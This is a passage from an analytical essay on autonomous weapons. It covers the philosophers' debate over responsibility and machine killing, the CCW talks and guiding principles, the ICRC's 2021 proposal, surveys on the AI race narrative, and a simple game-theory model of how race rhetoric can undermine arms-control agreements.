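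Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An officer who volunteers for this has less ground to complain that being blamed is unfair. But the victims' families would still be blaming someone who did not make the decision to attack.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, uses "autonomy" in an engineer's sense that implies no free will. He concludes that responsibility for autonomous weapons works as it does for other weapons, and that a human must always bear it.

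Arkin's argument is stronger for the weapons that states were discussing. Sparrow concedes that existing systems resemble artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray. A loitering munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank hasn't made a choice in Sparrow's sense. The practical problem is that nobody may be criminally liable for the error. Heyns points out that commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them, and doubts that commanders will understand the software well enough for this test to work. Heyns suggests naming the responsible person before each use, recording every lethal engagement and relying more on the responsibility of states. An army could meet these conditions on using the weapons without a ban.

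### Whether a machine may decide to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that nobody may be killed without an informed human decision about that use of force, however well the machines perform. Asaro compares this with a fair trial, where a defendant is entitled to argue before someone who can ask whether the rule fits the case, even if a computer might make fewer mistakes than a judge. Asaro also argues that the person deciding whether to use force needs training, information and time to think.

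For Heyns, the overriding question is whether machines should decide who dies, because if they should not, saving lives cannot justify letting them. The moral objection also applies to killing enemy soldiers, whom the legal arguments about civilians leave out.

Critics reply that armies already kill in ways that fail this test. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to later work by Sparrow, denies any moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones. Gunners who shell a wood do not consider each soldier hiding in it. If their decision to fire is enough to make the attack acceptable, a commander's decision to launch an autonomous munition over the same wood seems to be enough too.

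Asaro could answer that the gunners know an attack is about to happen, while the commander lets the machine determine whether to attack and whom. The difference is real, but it shrinks with the search area and flying time. A munition that searches one wood for two minutes is much closer to a shell than one that searches a province for a day. The argument therefore supports strict limits on time and place more clearly than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

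### Whether software can apply the law

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots would be unable to obey the law of war, because obeying it often requires judging people's intentions. A soldier has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, though the two may behave alike. Asaro gives a more precise example, the rule that civilians lose protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. Red Cross guidance sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots at a soldier to stop a robbery does not meet the last condition. An attacker has to understand the situation to apply that condition, and the techniques used in chess programs do little to help a machine do so.

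Arkin answers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* by comparing machines with real soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

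Arkin argued that a robot would have no anger or fear and no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when unsure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It could also combine information from many sensors and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids.

The survey shows that soldiers often behave badly, which few people on either side doubted, but it contains no evidence that robots would behave better. Arkin's team had tested its prototype only in simulation, and listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. Arkin did not expect success to come soon or easily, and expected it mainly in narrow tasks during wars between states. For these reasons, he thought a ban was premature but supported Heyns's moratorium.

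The campaigners' case was also weak where it relied on what software could not yet do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, told diplomats in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons because of the technology of the day. Software for recognising objects was already improving quickly, and a ban based on software's limits loses support with each advance. Asaro's argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on performance.

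The United States made a broader claim, that autonomy can spare civilians even where soldiers obey the law. It set this out in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which starts from the point that civilians also die in lawful attacks. In the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), it listed five ways in which the technology could help:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves;
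- better awareness of where civilians are;
- better estimates of what a strike will do;
- faster and more accurate identification, selection and engagement of targets;
- less need to fire at once in self-defence.

Of the benefits the United States cited, only faster selection and engagement of targets clearly requires an autonomous weapon. An army could add a self-destruct mechanism to a munition even if a person approves every strike, and could give that person better maps of where civilians are. The crew of a remotely piloted vehicle can already wait before firing back, because they are not in it. Much of the American case is therefore an argument for better military software in general, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of those benefits intact. The case is much stronger for defense against missiles, because a person is too slow to respond to them.

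### Speed and escalation

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs drove the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points, or 9 percent. Asaro uses this "flash crash" to show how autonomous weapons on opposing sides might start or widen a war that neither government wanted, if one side's system reacted to a movement by the other's and set off a response. Nobody can test such an encounter beforehand, because rivals do not share their software.

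Heyns adds that leaders who risk no soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. Some scholars object that this argument would count against any technology that makes war less bloody, including precision bombs. Heyns replies that lowering soldiers' risk is different from removing it altogether for one side.

Supporters of the weapons can apply Arkin's point about self-preservation to escalation. A ship's captain who may have seconds to live has a strong reason to fire, whereas a robot can take the first hit. This argument works if armies program their robots to wait, but in a contest between fast weapons, the side that waits may lose. Sparrow expected that once one country could field weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. The flash crash is only an analogy, and the decade's debate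 produced little direct evidence about weapons. But the analogy probably understates the danger in one respect, because no one can stop two armies at war the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

### What governments wanted

By April 2018 many governments wanted binding rules. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that Austria and others had proposed a negotiating mandate, and that a group of African states wanted to ban weapons outside human control. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. By 2020 about thirty countries supported a ban.

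The United States said in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) that it saw value in continuing the discussions. At the expert group's first session, in November 2017, it explained why it doubted that new law was needed. Its paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons.

Russia was more openly reluctant. In December 2016 it asked whether it was too early to create the expert group, but didn't block the decision. In a working paper for the November 2017 session, Russia argued that the main problem in the discussion was the lack of working examples of these weapons. It accepted that states had sometimes banned weapons in advance, but thought this class was too broad and too poorly understood for such a ban. It also wanted to avoid harming civilian robotics. A year later Russia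 opposed giving the group another ten days of meetings, and the group met for seven days in 2019.

Talk of a national AI race spread during 2017, so the papers from that November do not clearly predate it. Their reasoning is older, however, since Britain had argued from existing law in 2013 and the Pentagon had kept its options open since 2012. Neither the United States nor Russia based its case on a race. Jurist reports much the same positions in November 2026, with the United States preferring voluntary norms and Russia relying on existing law. Race narratives therefore probably did not create these objections, though they may have made them harder to give up.

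China, by contrast, said in April 2018 that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It defined these weapons by the same five traits as in its 2022 paper, so the ban would have covered very little. The proposal let China side with the majority while giving up very little, which may be why the United States and Russia felt no pressure to match it.

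### The eleven guiding principles

The expert group agreed ten principles in 2018 and one more in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November. They are not legally binding. States accepted that:

- (a) humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons;
- (b) humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine;
- (c) the interaction between people and machines should ensure that use is lawful, in a form that depends on the circumstances and the weapon;
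- (d) states must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command;
- (e) states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful;
- (f) developers and buyers should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation;
- (g) risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment;
- (h) states should consider how the technology could help them obey the law;
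- (i) policy should not treat the machines as if they were human;
- (j) nothing agreed should hamper peaceful uses;
- (k) the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the matter, and it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

The principles settled one of the philosophers' disputes, at least on paper, since no government could now excuse an unlawful strike by saying that the machine had decided. Campaigners could cite the principles' language on human responsibility, and the United States could cite principle (h), which it treated as support for its argument about sparing civilians.

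The guiding principles leave open how much control a person must have, and at what stage. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes, among the uses of autonomous functions, attacking specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The Red Cross considers autonomous weapons dangerous because of that lack of knowledge. Both the United States and the Red Cross could endorse principle (c), because it doesn't specify what kind of human-machine interaction is enough. The principles also don't define the weapons, prohibit any of them, or specify whether new law is needed.

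### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states turn its two-tier approach into new binding rules.

The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would probably cover a munition that kept learning in the field and so changed what it classified as a tank. Many lawyers would say existing law already forbids much of this, so the ban would mainly make the standard explicit.

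The ban on weapons that target people would rule out the South Korean sentry robot's automatic mode. The ICRC's legal reason for the ban was the difficulty of recognising soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and its ethical reason was close to Asaro's. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain lawful even though it kills their crews. This exception is hard to justify on the ethical ground, since a machine also selects the strike that kills the crew. It is easier to justify on the legal ground, because soldiers seldom surrender from inside a moving tank and a sensor can recognise the vehicle.

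The restrictions would apply to every autonomous weapon that remained. Besides the limits on targets, time, area and surroundings, they would limit the scale of each use so that a person could judge it in relation to a specific attack. People would also have to be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles on the open sea would meet all of these conditions. The Harpy, which Heyns describes as a "fire-and-forget" weapon, would meet the limit on targets but probably not the requirement for supervision, unless its users could call it off. The proposal is much less strict than Asaro's demand for a human decision before every use of lethal force. It applies the practical lesson of the earlier arguments, that danger grows with the variety of targets and with the area and time in which a weapon may search. It also gave governments that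 disliked a total ban something specific to negotiate.

### The Review Conference of December 2021

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, which can change the convention's direction. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the sixth, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, would open negotiations. The expert group met earlier that month to prepare recommendations but could not agree on any substantive ones. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and Russia still maintained that existing law was sufficient.

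Under the consensus rule, that was enough to prevent a negotiating mandate. The conference gave the expert group ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out "possible measures". The group could use the convention's existing protocols as an example but was not instructed to write a new one. Campaigners urged sympathetic governments to negotiate elsewhere, as governments had done over landmines, but none immediately offered to host the talks.

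## The idea of a national AI race and its effect on opinion

In mid-2017, a few months before the expert group first met, governments began to say that their own country had to come first in AI. They meant AI as a whole, including speech recognition and factory robots as well as weapons. The idea matters to the Geneva talks if it made voters or officials less willing to accept limits on weapons. Researchers have studied its effect on voters much more than its effect on officials.

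### From China's plan to the American commission

China's State Council published a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a first-mover advantage for China. It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced nations by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

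Much of the plan has little to do with outcompeting other countries. The council admitted that China was behind in basic theory, high-end chips and software. It hoped AI would help with medical care, pollution and an ageing population, and it wanted China to share open-source code and take part in managing AI globally. But it also wanted civilian and military researchers to exchange results and AI to strengthen national defence. A foreign defence ministry could reasonably pay more attention to the military goals than to the social ones.

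Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin gave a "science lesson" to open the Russian school year and told pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Some news outlets took this as a threat. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, points out that Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. Putin promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. He also predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones and that the side with the better drones would win.

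The sentence about ruling the world was quoted much more widely than the offer to share. Paul Scharre, who later wrote the study of AI and arms control with Lamberth, opened CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) with that sentence. By then, Scharre wrote, the view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

In the United States, a 2018 defence bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had fifteen members from industry, universities and the security services. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their final report in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). In their opening letter, they told Americans that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". NSCAI's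 *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* advised the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

The commission also rejected a global treaty banning autonomous weapons. According to Defense One (2021), the commissioners concluded that armies could use these weapons lawfully and had already done so, and that the Pentagon had adequate procedures for ensuring lawful use. VentureBeat reported that they also expected China and Russia to ignore any ban. They preferred international standards for developing, testing and using the weapons, and talks with Russia and China on preventing crises. They wanted only people to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. They also wrote, in a passage Klein quoted in the *South China Morning Post*, that the United States could compete with China without ending joint research.

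The same fifteen people therefore held that America must win a contest with China and that it should refuse a ban. This is the clearest link from these years between the race narrative and opposition to a treaty, but it is weaker than it first appears. American diplomats had already made the commission's legal argument in Geneva in 2017. The commission also expected two particular governments to cheat, and it could have reached that judgement without believing in a race. The race narrative probably made cheating seem more dangerous, because a country that keeps a ban while its rival breaks it loses far more than a battle if the leader in AI will also lead the world.

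### Critics and defenders

Academics objected almost at once to calling AI development a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The distinction matters because a false belief in a race can start a real one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the language reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers, but they wanted people to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration.

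Other critics rejected the description of AI development as an arms race. Heather Roff gave a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the subtitle "The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that it's unclear what it would mean for a nation to win at machine learning, because it is a collection of methods that can do things as different as recognising objects in photographs and composing symphonies. They compared American anxiety about China with earlier fears of Soviet technology in the 1950s and of Japanese industry in the 1980s. The Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney has since argued that American talk of a race also revives old racist fears of China.

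Scharre objected to the arms race narrative on safety grounds. In *Killer Apps* he called it a mistaken view of the risks that also creates new ones. In 2021 he denied that there was an AI arms race, but warned that militaries that believed in one might skimp on testing and field unsafe systems.

In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz took a position between the two camps. He thought an arms race was coming, but he expected many separate races involving many countries and some armed groups, rather than a single race between the United States and China. He reasoned that AI is software with many uses, more like electricity than a battleship.

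Defenders of the race narrative replied that the rivalry was real and that Americans needed to hear about it. In 2020, Crispin Rovere answered the critics in a *National Interest* article whose title called the AI race an arms race. Nurkin and Rodriguez's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019) is a strategy paper from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. According to its foreword, the United States had no government-wide approach to acquiring AI, and losing the lead then would endanger the international order that American power supports. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the commission's report as the start of a national technology strategy, which it argued America needed because China was gaining fast.

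Each side was partly right about the facts. AI has no finishing line, and one country can benefit from it without another losing. But Pascal and Hwang also expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to weapons for the foreseeable future, which now looks wrong. Jungherr and colleagues note that by 2026 autonomous drones were giving soldiers in Ukraine a tactical advantage, and the United States had reportedly used AI to select targets for its air strikes on Iran.

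The two sides also agreed on more than their titles suggest. Pascal and Hwang called American leadership in AI "imperative" and thought military AI worth paying for. They praised the commission's interim report for proposing talks with China and Russia, and complained only that these proposals had received too little attention. The critics and defenders disagreed about whether calling the rivalry a race does more good, by getting governments to act, than harm, by making them less willing to deal with each other.

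The idea of a national AI race does seem to get governments to act, at least in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. Sacks is a critic of the narrative, but her remark concedes that it works. This is awkward for the narrative's defenders, because if talk of China can change what Congress will fund, it can probably also change which arms control agreements Congress will support. Some Chinese scholars have the same worry about their own side. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the language of a race risks deepening mistrust in both countries.

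### How common the language was

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how widely AI is described as a race in a study called *Mainframes*. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. They looked for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more actors, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then recorded whether each writer or speaker used the idea to explain the world, used it to urge a change of policy, or criticised it.

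The number of articles with race language rose over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before Putin's lesson. Journalists were writing about AI far more often by 2019, and a growing share of their articles did not mention a race. Most uses of race language were explanations, though appeals for action and criticism both became more common.

This doesn't mean that the idea of a national race was already fading in 2017, because the study also counted competition between companies. An article about two firms bidding for the same engineers would qualify, and news of the July 2015 open letter, in which researchers warned of an arms race, probably would too. The study excludes everything written in Chinese or Russian. It is more useful for identifying who used race language to urge action. In the United States, the people who did so most often came from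 technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments. Many of these people either decided how much to spend on AI or stood to receive the money, so their enthusiasm for the idea is poor evidence that it was true.

### Testing the messages on Americans

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether arguments about an AI arms race change people's minds. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other systems. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, while the others each read one of three additional messages.

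- The nationalist message argued that America should spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior White House security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy weapons they did not fully understand, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear war. It quoted Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
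- The common humanity message gave the same warning in the same words, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared disaster but thought that good management could make AI benefit the world.

All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below combine strong and moderate answers. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

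| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Nationalist | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

The nationalist message had no detectable effect. Support for military investment was, if anything, a point lower among those who read it. Support for cooperation was about three points lower, but with 500 people in a group, chance can easily produce a gap of that size. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but not a large one.

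Only the war message made a statistically significant difference, and only to views on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27 percent. This is presumably the relative fall in the average answer, which dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). It can't be a fall of 27 percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three points and the share who disagreed rose by six.

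Even this result is uncertain. Readers of the common humanity message saw the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, yet they supported military investment as much as the control group did, so the warning alone doesn't explain the fall. Musk's talk of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning's effect. The fall could also be due to chance, since the experiment compared three messages on two questions and found one clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe describe their survey's findings as more suggestive than conclusive.

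A more basic limit is that the control group also read that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of adding an argument about the race, not the effect of the race narrative itself. To measure that, some respondents would have to read a neutral account of Chinese and American AI that doesn't mention a race, and then answer questions that don't mention falling behind. The nationalist message may have had a weak effect only because the opening paragraph had already shifted respondents' opinions.

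Respondents' support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). In theory, military investment makes cooperation harder, but most respondents did not treat the two as alternatives. They may not have seen the conflict, or they may have thought, as Nixon did, that a country can arm and negotiate at once.

In the same survey, about 78 percent of those who considered a ban on using autonomous weapons said it was very or somewhat important for governments and companies to manage the issue carefully. But only about 23 percent of those asked thought it more likely than not that the United States and China could cooperate on such a ban, while 37 percent put the chance below 40 percent. People probably answered the question about cooperation after reading about the arms race, which may have made them more pessimistic.

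### Rivals, risk and support for the weapons

Telling people what an enemy is doing seems to affect their opinions more than appealing to their patriotism. In survey experiments Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them. A 2018 survey for the Brookings Institution also found that support for AI in warfare rises if adversaries are working on it. Neither finding is about the race narrative itself, since a person can learn that Russia is building a weapon without thinking that nations are in a race. But most versions of the narrative include claims about what adversaries are building, and these may be what makes it persuasive.

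Jungherr and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from other countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

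The autonomous system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. The survey question described a defensive system, and people would probably have liked an offensive one less.

People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military uses. People with hawkish views on the use of force were also more likely to support them, but to a lesser extent. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon, but was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined.

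Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as dangerous to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make others feel less secure, so they arm too. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous, and who expects other countries to build weapons with it, may conclude that their own country needs them too. If the race narrative affects opinion, it would do so through this reasoning. Another possible explanation is that people who think AI is important give higher ratings to everything about it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two.

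Other results in the survey fit the race narrative less well. The narrative is mostly about China, yet trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia tended to support military AI more. A nearby war seems to matter more to these Europeans than a technological contest with a distant power. However, the trust question was about whether each power behaves responsibly, and a person might trust China in that sense and still want to stay ahead of it.

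### How much Americans want to lead

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that the research organisation RAND conducted that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or more. Nearly identical shares gave those ratings when asked how worried they were about China becoming the leader. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race America had to win.

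Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm than the earlier survey. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54 percent against 34), and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The two surveys used different questions and scales, so their results don't show that enthusiasm fell in the year between them.

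RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It inferred that the worry comes from people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. If so, a politician who calls AI a race with China may be drawing on existing hostility more than creating it.

Saying that leadership is important also does not show what people would give up for it. Answers change when pollsters state the trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. The same firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey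 with a similar result, though the coalition of artists' organisations that paid for it campaigns for restrictions on AI.

The nearest thing to a test of the race narrative is a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project that divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". The pollsters first asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. Limits drew 66 percent and rapid development 19 percent. The pollsters asked again after questions about the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits fell to 50 percent, and support for rapid development rose to 33 percent.

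The pollsters had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after questions about something else. Respondents who had just answered several questions about a Chinese threat could also guess what the pollsters hoped to hear. The project published the results with advice on how to use them against restrictions. The 14-point rise is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much a few minutes of talk about an AI race can change American opinion. Even after those questions, more respondents wanted limits than speed. The poll also suggests that the narrative might harm a treaty most through doubts about compliance, since 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

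Outside the United States and China, people seem readier to regulate AI through international agreements. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international over national rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. One would expect this pattern if the race narrative were strongest in the two countries it describes as the main contestants. But citizens of a great power may also prefer national rules because their government can enforce them on its own large AI companies, whereas most countries can't. Views within China also vary. In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, students at elite Chinese universities leaned towards the view that safe AI requires cooperation between China and the United States.

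### From voters to negotiators

Surveys can show which policies the public would tolerate. On this evidence, an American president could sign or refuse to sign a treaty on autonomous weapons without defying public opinion. Voters like the country to lead in AI and distrust China, but they also dislike weapons that kill without human oversight and want to cooperate with China, so a government can find support for almost any position.

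That leaves officials a good deal of freedom. In 2018, American diplomats in Geneva opposed new law even though more than three-quarters of the Americans surveyed thought a ban on autonomous weapons was an important issue to manage, and no politician seems to have suffered politically for it. Most people have little reason to think about the subject until a pollster raises it. In China and Russia, where voters can't remove the government, public opinion is an even less reliable guide to what a delegation will accept.

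Negotiators also form their views differently from survey respondents. They work from written instructions and intelligence reports, defend positions their predecessors took years earlier, and have to consider the armed forces' plans. A paragraph about the Manhattan Project is unlikely to change their minds, and its failure to change the public's isn't evidence that years of speeches have had no effect on officials. Some officials also create the race narrative themselves. A defence minister who describes AI as a race may believe it, or may have found that it helps to win money from parliament, and a poll of the minister's voters can't show which.

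Jungherr and colleagues similarly note that their survey does not show how policymakers turn public attitudes into policy. Better evidence would come from comparing what a government said about autonomous weapons before and after its leaders began to describe AI as a race. This comparison reveals little for the United States and Russia, because both were reluctant to accept new law from early on. The narrative's influence would be easier to detect in governments that had once favoured a treaty or been undecided.

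## How a race can make agreement harder

A race narrative can change a government's decision even if no weapons change, because the decision depends partly on what the government expects its rival to do. Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, both own loitering munitions that can strike with or without an operator's approval. Each government can keep the approval requirement (restraint) or equip its army to strike without approval (building). Both governments might prefer mutual restraint and still end up building.

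### The security dilemma and software

Neighbouring states A and B face a security dilemma. A may want faster munitions only to stop an invasion, but they would attack tanks equally well on B's side of the border. If B responds by building its own, A's generals will take this as proof that they were right to worry.

Software makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to see. B can photograph A's launchers but cannot tell from the photographs whether an operator will approve the strikes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI in general cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

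When the evidence is this ambiguous, B's leaders have to rely on what they already believe about A. If A's politicians have spent years promising to win the AI race, B's leaders will probably see an order for new munitions as part of that effort, even if A's army ordered them to guard the border.

### A game with two states

The invented numbers in the table illustrate how little a belief may have to change. They give the value of each outcome to A. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

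| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 1 |
| A builds | 3 | 2 |

If both states hold back, each gets 4, because they avoid the expense of the weapons and the risk of an accidental war. A state that builds alone gains a military advantage but also faces costs and foreign protests, so it gets 3. If both build, each gets 2, because they pay for the weapons and gain no advantage over each other. A state that holds back while the other builds is exposed and gets 1.

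Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A's best choice is to do whatever B does, so A has to guess what B will do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, or 1 + 3*p*, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least as likely to hold back as to build.

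At *p* = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.8 and building 2.6. At *p* = 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and building 2.4. If a year of speeches about B's determination to win lowers A's estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, A will build, even though B has bought nothing and A's preferences have not changed. If B's estimate falls in the same way, B will also build. Each state then gets 2 instead of 4, and each can point to the other's weapons to justify its suspicion.

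The same speeches would not change A's policy if they lowered its estimate from 0.9 to 0.7. A narrative therefore matters most when a government is already close to undecided, and the size of a shift in opinion does not reliably predict its effect on policy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar result with a much more elaborate model. Two competitors develop a technology that could ruin them both, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. In the version where each would rather stop if the other does, low trust makes both race until disaster strikes. High trust makes an endless race very unlikely, and at middling levels of trust either outcome can occur. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh say it may also apply to the United States and China. A narrative that portrays the other country as bent on winning whatever the consequences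 would lower this kind of trust.

### When the prize grows

A narrative can also change how much each outcome seems to be worth. If A's leaders come to believe that the country leading in AI will rule the others, holding back alone looks far worse to them. If the value of holding back alone falls from 1 to −3, A has to be at least 83 percent sure that B will hold back before A does so too.

If that value stays at 1 but the prize rises, so that A's leaders think building alone is worth 5, then building is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is exactly 1 more than restraint is worth, whatever A believes about B, so A would build even if it were certain that B would hold back. If B's leaders see the same prize, both states build and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone no longer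 helps.

Detection can help. Suppose B has a probability *d* of discovering A's new munitions, and that B would respond by building its own before A can profit. The value to A of breaking an agreement that B is keeping falls to 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. A has no reason to break the agreement if this value is at most 4, which requires *d* to be at least one third.

If *d* is exactly one third, A must be certain that B is complying to prefer restraint. Better detection lets A accept more doubt, partly because A can also catch B and respond. If each has an even chance of catching the other, A prefers restraint as long as it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to comply, the same threshold as in the original game.

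A bigger prize requires better detection. If A's leaders think building alone is worth 10, *d* must be at least three quarters. Exaggerated claims about what winning would bring can therefore defeat a treaty whose inspectors would have been good enough for a smaller prize. This seems to me the most direct way a race narrative can damage arms control. Coe and Vaynman's work on secret arming suggests that the closer monitoring a larger prize requires may also expose more than a state will tolerate.

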